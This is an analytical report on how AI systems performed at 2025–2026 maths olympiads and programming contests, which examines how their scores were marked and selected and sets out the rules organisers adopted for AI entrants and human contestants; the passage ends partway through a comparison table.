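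Even so, the procedure addresses some of the complaints about 2025. A company that sends its proofs to the organisers isn't marking its own work, and a deadline stops it from spending another week improving a failed proof. The ban on human help also forbids staff from picking the best of a hundred attempts, which was one of Kevin Buzzard's worries. In 2025, though, the IMO's president said the organisation could not check whether people had helped, and checking would have been just as hard in 2026 if companies still ran their systems on their own machines.

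### The first perfect scores

Xiaohongshu is best known for a social media app called RedNote in English. Its model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42 out of 42 at the company's first IMO. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI model, but Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia on the day the article appeared, so the order matters little.

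Official marking did separate the systems that entered. NVIDIA's open system, which only just reached gold, finished 12 points below the two Chinese systems.

Xiaohongshu said it would release dots-note-3.0 openly, and on 14 August it published dots3-note Preview, a model with 280 billion parameters that anyone may download and use commercially. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), a post for the consultancy DataNorth, reports that, by the developer's account, the system that earned the perfect IMO score used a branch of the model inside a purpose-built harness. The harness had the model generate proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Xiaohongshu did not include that system in the August release, so the score is weak evidence of what the downloadable model can do by itself. The o3 model sold to customers in 2025 similarly differed from the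 system that had been tested.

### The missing developers

There seems to be no public record of an official entry from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They may have entered without announcing it. AFP wrote that other companies might announce scores in the following days, and the known terms don't oblige an entrant to publish a disappointing one. Anthropic did report an IMO score that month, but it came from a test the company ran itself, and Anthropic didn't mention sending anything to the organisers.

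OpenAI was also a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. It gave every gold medallist and every winner of the Maryam Mirzakhani award a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro. Its relations with the IMO had evidently survived the previous year's quarrel over the timing of its announcement. Sponsoring an olympiad lets a company get its product to the best young mathematicians without risking a bad score, though whether this influenced OpenAI is a guess.

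### An investor's test

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to four AI systems: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. He reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42, and concluded that the frontier had moved "well past IMO math".

The result calls for some caution because Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, which gives Das an interest in at least one of the scores. AFP also didn't report who marked the proofs or how strictly, and scores for written proofs depend a good deal on the marking.

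### Anthropic's own test

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 24 July with Claude Opus 5, the model had to write a rigorous proof for each problem without tools or a harness, within 256,000 tokens of output. It wrote four independent solutions per problem, 24 in all. One came from a second attempt at a lower reasoning setting, because the model had run out of tokens on the first.

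A model drafted the marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against public solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older Claude models then marked every solution. A solution counted as correct only if all three models agreed, and all 24 passed. Anthropic also asked human experts to mark the first solution to each problem. It made that choice in advance so it couldn't select the most convincing proof after seeing the results. The experts gave each of the six solutions seven points, for a total of 42.

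The human marks are the best evidence here, because Anthropic sells Opus 5 and two of the three automatic markers were Anthropic's own. However, Anthropic also recruited the experts who gave the human marks. Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, two months before the exam, so the model is unlikely to have learned the solutions in training.

The repeated attempts are useful because a single perfect paper shows little about reliability. A model with an 88% chance of solving each problem would solve 24 out of 24 about one time in twenty, yet it would produce a perfect six-problem paper less than half the time. Opus 5 is probably more reliable than that, but even this unusually careful test can't rule out an 88% success rate.

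### Gold for twelve cents

Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran eight models inside that tool and published their solutions. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports these scores and prices:

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
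| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

AI models did all the marking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being shown the names of the models that wrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Two of the markers came from the companies at the top of the table. Hiding the names reduces the risk of favouritism, but a model might still prefer proofs written in a style like its own.

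The larger flaw is that Cline ran each model several times and kept its best mark on each problem. A user with a new problem has no marks, so they cannot pick the best attempt this way.

Cline's headline claim of a twelve-cent gold medal is rather weak. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, on the best of several attempts. The twelve cents covers only that attempt, not the others or the work of fixing bugs in Cline's tool. Cline also has a commercial reason to show that cheap models do well inside its product. The test does show that a small open-weight model can sometimes write complete proofs for three of the six problems at very low cost.

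Kimi K3 scored 35 here and 42 in Das's test. The difference might come from the software around the model, stricter marking, or luck, but the two reports don't give enough detail to tell. Das's score is plausible, since the same model also got full marks in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*. Still, the seven-point gap equals the value of a whole problem, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between unofficial scores. Two markers might easily disagree over the single point that Claude Fable 5 lost on problem 3.

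### A year's difference

In July 2025 outsiders could read the proofs behind the two scores of 35, but they could not rerun the models to see how often they failed. By late July 2026 they could rerun a model that scored 42. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in Cline's test cost about a thirtieth of the $108 that Balunović and colleagues had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier, and Cline links to other groups that got the same perfect score. Anyone who doubts Anthropic's result for Opus 5 can give the model the six problems and hire a mathematician to mark the answers. Official marking would have been stricter and more trusted, but it would have shown only how the model did on one attempt.

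So OpenAI and Anthropic very probably had models capable of a gold medal, despite the missing entries. Google DeepMind's position is less clear because none of the three tests included a Gemini model as a contestant, though Anthropic and Cline both used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark answers. Google's system had scored 35 points a year earlier, so the company could probably have done at least as well in 2026.

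### When everyone gets full marks

The difficulty of the problems seems to have been spread more evenly in 2026 than in 2025, which made the exam a better test in that respect. According to Cline's figures, the median student got full marks on problems 1 and 4, two points on problem 5, one on problem 2 and none on problems 3 and 6. The open-weight models scored between 16 and 35 in total, and lost most of their points on problems 2, 3 and 6, which were also the hardest for students.

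However, the exam can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Celia, dots-note-3.0, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all have the maximum score of 42, so one could be far better at mathematics than another without scoring higher. A tie between students suggests similar ability under similar conditions, but this tie doesn't, because the scores were obtained with different software and under different marking.

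Harder tests still separated the leading models that summer. On the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath, 49 questions that MathArena drew from recent research papers, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Opus 5 without tools, 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the first two is about two questions, which is weak evidence of a real difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly behind. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, so FrontierMath is unlikely to separate the best models for long either.

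A perfect score also makes it impossible to tell from the IMO how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. The gap was more than 20 points in 2025, but none could show in 2026 because a public model already had every point available. OpenAI did have a stronger model, however. About two weeks after the exam, it announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 a problem, at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

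## Lab systems in elite programming contests

In a programming contest, contestants submit programs, and an automatic judge runs them on hidden test cases and returns a score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay out of the Kaggle prizes but have both taken part in these contests, where they submit only the programs their models write and keep the models on their own servers. In 2025, OpenAI's systems finished second, sixth and, unofficially, first in three of the hardest contests. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at a contest in Tokyo, and an NVIDIA system outscored the best student at the informatics olympiad.

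### AtCoder's ten-hour final

The Japanese company AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals each year. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must compute exact answers quickly. In the heuristic division, nobody can find the perfect answer in the time available, so contestants compete to write the program that finds the best answer.

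Sakana AI, a startup that enters these contests, describes a typical problem from a later one. The player owns machines that produce apples and machines that build those machines, and has to decide what to upgrade at each of 500 steps. There are too many possible plans to try them all. A common approach starts with a greedy plan, which takes whatever looks best at each step, and then improves it by simulated annealing. The program makes a small random change and keeps it if the score rises. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a plan that no small change can improve. It accepts fewer of these changes as time runs out.

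The July 2025 final gave contestants one problem and ten hours, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). They could submit once every five minutes, or about 120 times at most. The ranking they saw during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each contestant's last submission on fresh inputs, which serves the same purpose as Kaggle's private leaderboard. OpenAI sponsored the contest, and first prize was 500,000 yen (a few thousand dollars).

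OpenAI's system competed against the finalists in a special "Humans vs AI" match. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it ran on its own for the full ten hours, under the same rules as the human contestants. It lost only to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as about 1.81 trillion points and the AI's as 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%.

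OpenAI didn't say which model it had used. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) calls it specially adapted, and Government Technology calls it custom. But a year later, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had stressed that it hadn't trained any of its contest systems for the specific event they entered. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had adapted the software around the model, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

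### The informatics olympiad of 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. School students compete individually on six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, which are versions of the same task that vary in difficulty. A slow program might solve a subtask with short inputs but fail one with long inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. If one program solves only a 30-point subtask and another solves only a 50-point one, the contestant gets 80 points.

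In August 2025, OpenAI entered the International Olympiad in Informatics through an online track for AI systems, with the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the human contestants. Sheryl Hsu, a researcher at the company, said its system beat every other AI entrant and all but five of the 330 human contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). OpenAI's result rose from the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024, when its system narrowly missed a bronze medal, to the 98th in 2025.

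OpenAI also changed its method between 2024 and 2025. Its 2024 system, o1-ioi, combined extra training on code with a hand-engineered procedure for producing and choosing solutions, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The system also worked on each subtask separately. In 2025, OpenAI used an ensemble of general models, none of them trained specially for the IOI.

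Under a cap of 50 submissions, a system can still write thousands of programs, test them on its own machines and submit the most promising. OpenAI's announcement didn't make clear how many candidate programs its system had for each problem or how it chose among them. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA published those details for their own system in 2026.

### Twelve problems in Baku

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours. The 2025 World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September, with 139 teams and 12 problems. The ICPC gives no partial credit, so a program has to pass every hidden test. It ranks teams that solve the same number of problems by penalty time, which is the total number of minutes from the start of the contest to each accepted solution, plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem.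 A team that solves a problem in minute 40 after two rejected attempts gets 80 penalty minutes.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems, one more than the best university team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). It received the problems in the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official judge, which evaluated them in parallel with the teams' entries.

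Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the system worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and then improved their programs based on all the agents' attempts.

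No university team solved problem C, which was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. A duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used a theorem from game theory to show that the right priorities are the ones that constrain the flow most. The flow forms a bowl when plotted against the priorities, so a program can find the minimum by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that can't contain it.

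### What GPT-5 solved

OpenAI used two models in Baku. GPT-5, which had been on sale since August, solved 11 of the problems, all at the first attempt according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*. An unreleased experimental model solved the last and hardest problem after nine submissions. If the ninth was the one that passed, the eight failures would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time. That penalty would not have changed OpenAI's placing, because no other entrant solved all 12 problems.

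A public model therefore equalled the best university team, although GPT-5 had missed even a bronze medal when MathArena tested it on that summer's IMO problems. This is partly because a model can check a program far more easily than a proof. OpenAI's system in Baku could run code but had no internet access, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, whereas neither company's IMO system had used tools. MathArena also tested GPT-5 with its own software, and OpenAI may have used much better software and much more computing power in Baku.

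The result does not establish that the internal model was only slightly stronger than GPT-5. GPT-5 left only one problem on which the internal model could show an advantage. The two models also worked as an ensemble, and if the internal model helped choose which of GPT-5's programs to submit, GPT-5 might have needed more attempts by itself.

Accounts of the last problem are hard to reconcile. The Decoder later wrote that no human team had solved it either. The best human team solved 11 problems and no human team solved C, so the last problem would have to be C, which Gemini solved within half an hour. Either OpenAI's models took a long time on a problem that Gemini solved quickly, or The Decoder was mistaken.

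### What an automatic judge can verify

Automatic judging avoids the disputes over marking that surrounded the IMO. At the IOI and ICPC, every program must pass the same tests within the time and memory limits. OpenAI chose the markers for its IMO proofs but could not do so in Baku. Google also published its programs, so anyone with the test cases can rerun them.

Passing the tests is a slightly weaker standard than being correct, because a flawed program can pass if no test case exposes the flaw. This is also true of the students' programs, so it hardly affects a comparison with them.

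The judge also records failures, such as the nine submissions OpenAI's internal model needed for one ICPC problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how many IMO proofs they discarded in 2025. A company that competes live can't easily hide a bad result. OpenAI lost to Psyho in public at an event it had paid for, which makes its later wins at AtCoder more informative than medals announced after a private run.

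ICPC confirmed to Google that the company's solutions were complete and accepted, but Google's announcement states that this did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". As at the IMO, no one checked how much computing power was used, what attempts were discarded or whether humans helped. TechRepublic writes that the AI systems had the same memory limits and hardware as the students. That can only refer to the machines that ran the finished programs, since GPT-5 couldn't run on a contestant's desktop computer.

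Automatic judging makes it easy to test released models on the same problems after a contest. Vals AI, an independent tester, keeps a leaderboard of models on IOI problems. It chose the IOI partly because the best models were nearing full marks at the IMO and partly because of reported problems with IMO marking. Scores on the leaderboard vary widely, and the model in 47th place got 2.44%. These later tests are weaker than a live contest in one way, because newer models may have learned the published solutions in training.

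### Sakana AI among the human contestants

AtCoder also holds regular heuristic contests with around a thousand entrants. With AtCoder's permission, Sakana AI has been entering its program, ALE-Agent, under the username fishylene. In May 2025 it came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December 2025 it won the four-hour contest with the apple machines, ahead of 804 people.

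ALE-Agent relies on other companies' closed models. During the four-hour contest, it called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times. It had the models write many programs at once, ran them, summarised what had worked and used the summaries to write the next batch. It submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place in the provisional ranking. The run cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 for the models.

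Its winning program followed the usual approach of a greedy start and simulated annealing, with two additions. It assigned a value to machines that were not yet running, which made the greedy method more likely to invest early. During annealing, it sometimes rebuilt a large part of the plan at once, which helped it abandon a poor overall strategy. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the result exceeded what the problem's author had expected.

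Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method requires insight from experiments. The result stunned him, but after reading the logs he still thought people were better at gaining that insight. He attributed the agent's win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning.

ALE-Agent's full contest record, which Sakana AI also published, is better evidence of its ability than one win. Its rating across all its contests would place it 66th among active users. An entrant at that level can win occasionally, particularly if the problem suits it.

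The case still shows how contest rules affect whether closed models can be used. Sakana AI used two of that month's strongest closed models to compete against people in a live ranking, without any help from OpenAI or Google. Kaggle's ban on internet access would have ruled out both models. AtCoder required only a program it could run, so the models could write the entry without their parameters being disclosed.

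### OpenAI returns to Tokyo

The match between people and AI was an official part of the World Tour Finals in July 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced an exhibition with an agent from OpenAI and a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen for a person who beat the agent and finished first. The heuristic final now ran over two days, with no submissions overnight. The longer format may have been expected to help people, since Iwata had noticed that ALE-Agent did especially well in short contests.

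The organisers also picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho, who had beaten its predecessor, said it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed this was hard to predict.

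The algorithm final was held the next day. OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to compete in that division in 2025, but this time the system solved all five problems in seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

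The difficulty of the problems differed between the finalists and the AI system. No finalist solved C or E. The system solved A, B and C quickly but needed about three hours for D, which at least one finalist solved. It finished E later still. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour.

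Minaiev also disclosed more about the system than OpenAI had in 2025. It had no internet access, and it combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power on each problem. He thought OpenAI's models from six months earlier could not have solved most of the problems. GPT-5.6 was due for release that Thursday, so customers were about to get a similar model, but they would still have had to build the harness and pay for the computing power. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power it had used.

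### The 2026 informatics olympiad

The Decoder expected OpenAI to try the IOI next, but OpenAI seems to have no public result from the 2026 IOI. The best-documented AI run there was NVIDIA's.

The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) took place in Tashkent from 9 to 16 August, with 375 contestants from 92 countries and territories (Zhong, *IOI 2026*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score, 498.27 out of 600 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). The cutoff for gold was 361.12. NVIDIA's system scored 535.4. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on any IOI problem set.

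NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public. It used the same submission platform as the students, with the same time limits, no internet access and up to 50 submissions per problem. But the system was not an official contestant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run. NVIDIA is the only source for the claim that the system worked without outside help, so that claim is harder to trust than the score.

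The underlying model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters. To prepare it for programming contests, NVIDIA trained it on worked solutions written by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. NVIDIA used the 2025 IOI problems to choose its methods for the 2026 run. It plans to release the trained model.

### How 1,800 programs become 50

NVIDIA's procedure, GenCorrect, divides the 50 submissions for each problem into five rounds of ten. In the first round, the model writes up to 200 programs. The software discards those that don't compile, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs and submits one from each group, so that the submissions cover different ideas. The IOI judge returns a score for every subtask. In the next round, the model receives those scores and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve the subtasks already solved and help solve the rest.

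For the live run, NVIDIA expanded the last round to 1,000 programs. The model also wrote small programs that generated 100 valid test inputs, and the software ran every candidate on them. The model then wrote a script to rank the candidates, and the system submitted the top ten. Over five rounds, the system could write up to 1,800 programs for a problem, or 36 for each one it submitted.

Ficek and colleagues also measured how much the rounds added on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points. The smaller model, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters.

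| Model | One program per problem | After 10 submissions | After 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 360.6 | 468.2 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 343.9 | 502.0 |

Neither model comes near gold with a single program. The best open-weight model in the same tests, GLM-5.2, scored 66%, or 396 points, which is also too low for gold. With 50 submissions and feedback from the judge, even the small model passes the gold cutoff. The extra rounds helped much less on the ICPC problems, where the judge reveals only whether a program passed. Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 problems solved to 9.4, and Ultra-CC's from 9.0 to 9.6.

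A gold-medal score at the IOI therefore measures a model together with its selection procedure and computing budget. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had already reported gold-level results on the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems for another open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, but only after the problems were public.

NVIDIA accepted a weaker model in the live run because speed was so valuable. Storing the parameters at lower precision and changing some other settings made the system 3.7 times as fast but reduced its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. Running all of them through both five-hour sessions would have taken 7,600 GPU-hours for six problems. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the students and the system had the same time and submission limits but very unequal resources.

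After the olympiad, NVIDIA ran its standard procedure, without the expanded last round, five more times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72, and at least one was lower than Xu's. The live score was only about 14 points above that average and well within the range, so it is unclear whether the special preparations helped. NVIDIA's system was probably better than the best student at these six problems under these conditions, but it could have lost in a single live run.

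There is no 2026 ICPC World Finals result to compare with OpenAI's perfect score. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next World Finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them as 4 to 9 April 2027.

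## Rules for AI in human olympiads and programming contests

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AtCoder's four-hour contest in December 2025 by generating many candidate programs, testing them and keeping the best. AtCoder allowed the agent to work this way, but not the human contestants. Under rules that AtCoder (2025) had issued in June, people could ask a language model for ideas and code, but they couldn't have it run this process for them.

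Other organisers also treat people and AI companies differently. They forbid students from consulting AI models during a contest but may invite the companies that make them. The rules for contestants tend to be specific and strict, while those for companies are mostly short or unpublished. Few of the company rules prevent a company from withholding a bad result.

### What human contestants may do

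Codeforces, a website that runs frequent online programming contests, published its *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) on 14 September, after OpenAI released o1. According to The Decoder, o1 had outperformed about 93% of competitors in simulated Codeforces contests. Contestants may have AI translate a problem and use code completion for syntax and small suggestions. They may not give a model any part of the problem and ask for a solution, or ask it why the judge rejected their program. The rule also covers people who join a rated round unofficially, so there is no obvious way to run an AI system in one.

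Codeforces looks for cheats by checking whether contestants' programs share code that wasn't online before the round. This can catch two people who submit the same model's answer, but it may miss them because a model can write one algorithm in many ways. When a user raised this problem, the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, replied that an online contest can't strictly enforce all of its rules. Codeforces had also never been able to tell whether a contestant was getting ideas from a large team.

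AtCoder (2024) started with a milder rule in June that applied only to its beginner contests. Contestants couldn't paste the problem into a model but could still give it something they had written themselves. AtCoder exempted its harder contests because, according to *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*, they required more flexible thinking. By November it had banned nearly all AI use in its beginner and regular contests, and in October 2025 it extended the ban to the Grand Contest, the hardest of the three series (AtCoder, 2025).

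The main exception is translation, for which contestants must use AtCoder's own prompt telling the model only to translate. Contestants may search the web but should avoid reading the AI summaries above the results. AtCoder calls competitive programming "a competition based on participants' conscience" in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement of Generative AI*. It also threatens to block groups of users or take legal action if it finds many clear violations.

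The rules for heuristic contests changed last. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans most AI use in short contests from 29 August 2026, the month after OpenAI's system won in Tokyo. AtCoder wrote that models could now develop and improve a solution from the problem statement alone, and that people with more expensive AI subscriptions might have a large advantage. It still allows some code completion because heuristic programs are long. It plans separate divisions in the long contests for people working with and without AI.

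AtCoder doesn't want to keep tightening its bans, because it expects writing long programs without AI to become uncommon. It is considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would be the only AI contestants could use. This would give everyone similar computing power, as Kaggle's contest machines do.

Organisers of supervised contests can restrict devices and internet access. An ICPC contest in Thailand gives each team one computer without internet access. Another ICPC regional immediately disqualifies any contestant who has a banned device, even if they didn't use it, though teams may bring any amount of printed code. The IOI keeps phones out of the hall on competition days. It also tells team leaders, who translate the problems the evening before, not to use online AI tools. According to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), leaders get a machine-translation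 system with privacy guarantees, presumably so that the problems don't leak.

### A take-home test in Canada

Contests with looser supervision have had more trouble. In April 2025, the University of Waterloo withheld the results of a coding competition over suspected AI cheating (Look, 2025, *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating*). Students had submitted code they hadn't written.

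Canada also had a take-home test, the Repêchage, for students who had narrowly missed an invitation to the national mathematical olympiad. They had a week to solve about eight problems. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that the cutoff for advancing reached a perfect score for the first time, and that the organisers dropped the test because of cheating concerns.

The organisers' figures contradict the claim about the cutoff. The Canadian Mathematical Society (2026) reports that the lowest qualifying score rose from 71% in 2025 to 81% in 2026, and the median rose from 55% to 63%. Help from AI or easier problems could explain the increases.

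The test seems to have been dropped. In May 2026 the Canadian Mathematical Society still listed it as a route to the olympiad, but by late November the Society's *Canadian Mathematical Olympiad & Junior Olympiad* (2026) no longer did, and it gives no reason. Cheating is a plausible explanation, particularly as the Society has also tightened the open contest that feeds the olympiad. Only students who start that contest within a set two-and-a-half-hour period can now win prize money, and schools in the Americas receive the questions just an hour before the period begins. The Society attributes these changes to a "constantly evolving" competition landscape and doesn't mention AI.

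### How companies entered the informatics olympiad

The idea for the AI contest at the 2025 IOI came up in sponsorship talks. The IOI had lost a major sponsor after the 2024 event, and OpenAI was one of three new ones. The IOI's international committee as a whole had not taken part in those talks. In July 2025 the president told the committee that some AI companies had received invitations to compete.

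The day before the contest, the national delegations at the IOI learned how AI companies would take part. One company would compete on site, under supervision and at the same time as the students. Four others would compete remotely, where "the extent of human intervention could not be guaranteed", according to the IOI minutes. No company was allowed to announce its results for a week.

OpenAI competed in the online track, so it was presumably one of the four remote entrants. Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions* repeats the company's statement that its system had no internet access and chose for itself which programs to submit. The IOI's judge awarded OpenAI's score, which beat all but five of the 330 students, but outsiders have only the company's word that nobody helped the system.

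Delegates asked how much the companies were paying but didn't get a figure. In a straw poll, a solid majority were "mostly okay" with going ahead, provided this didn't commit them to future AI contests. The lack of transparency came up again in a motion to remove the president, which was mainly about other matters. The vote was 39 to 34 in favour, short of the required two-thirds majority.

The IOI's scientific committee later said it would prefer companies to bring their hardware to the olympiad, where the IOI would monitor them and enforce limits. The committee wanted to prevent human help and leaks of the problems.

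Such a rule would also limit computing power, because a company can fit only so many machines in a contest hall. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 chips in 2026. Even ordinary contest equipment was difficult to run in Sucre, Bolivia, the 2025 host city. The building lost power for 20 minutes on the first competition day, and the backup generator didn't work. The committee's preference evidently didn't become a general requirement, since NVIDIA ran its system without IOI supervision in 2026.

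### The fullest rulebook

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest in which secondary-school students solve machine-learning problems, created a separate track for AI systems for its August 2026 event in Astana, Kazakhstan. The IOAI rulebook (2026) is much more detailed than anything the other olympiads have published. IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026), a Q&A page for entrants, adds to the rulebook and differs from it on a few points.

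Registered organisations could enter up to three systems remotely, at most one of which could use an internal model. Each organisation could enter one system for free, or two if it sponsored the IOAI, and each additional system cost €25,000. A non-sponsor would therefore pay €50,000 to enter three, plus its own computing costs.

In companies with more than 500 employees, IOAI counted each unit led by its own vice-president as a separate organisation, and gave Google DeepMind as an example. A company with four such units could therefore enter twelve systems, including four with internal models.

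On each of two days, the AI systems would get the students' three problems when the students' round began and have six hours to solve them. Each system had to write code that trained a machine-learning model, then submit it to Kaggle, which would run it on a single graphics card and score it. The limit was 50 submissions per problem. The rules did not limit the hardware a company could use to run the AI system itself.

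Under the rulebook, humans could "only initiate the run", though staff could watch the output and restart a failed service. Staff had to start the system with a prompt from IOAI, and if it stopped, a second standard prompt was used to continue the run. The system itself had to submit a short technical report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end of each day.

IOAI also required entrants to declare whether their systems used the internet, private tools, several agents or prompts written by people. It expected them to publish the time, the cost in dollars and the number of tokens used. None of the other contests seems to have asked for this.

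The published scores would have been less informative. IOAI planned to rank the systems separately from the students and release only percentiles, which depend on who else enters. A system that solved half the tasks could come first or last, depending on how many its rivals solved. IOAI also reserved comparisons with students for itself, so a company couldn't announce that its system had beaten all but five of them.

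The rulebook allowed only open-weight and publicly accessible models to win medals, because the jury had to be able to reproduce the results. The page for entrants describes a different check: a company gives jury members a confidential log of everything the system did. Each entrant could nominate a representative to the jury, but neither document says whether that person could inspect a rival's log. A company with an unreleased model might well hesitate to hand over such a log.

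IOAI wrote in July that several major AI labs had expressed interest in entering. It scheduled the awards for the second half of September, about six weeks after the olympiad. By early December, it did not appear to have published a list of entrants or any results.

### The rules side by side

The tables cover the main events in which AI systems worked on the same problems as human contestants. "None known" means no public rule is known, although there may have been a private agreement.

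| Contest | Timing | Human help | Submissions | Disclosure of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Proofs due two days after the exam | IMO could not check | No known limit | None required |
| IMO 2026 | After the exam, with a time limit | Banned, according to one entrant | No known limit | None known |
| IOI 2025 | Students' time limit | Supervised on site only | 50 per problem | None known |
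| ICPC 2025 | Alongside the students | Not verified | No known limit | None known |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | Alongside the finalists | None known | One every five minutes | None known |
| IOAI 2026 | Alongside the students | Starting and restarting only | 50 per problem | Cost, time and tokens |

| Contest | Who marks | Embargo | Must poor scores appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
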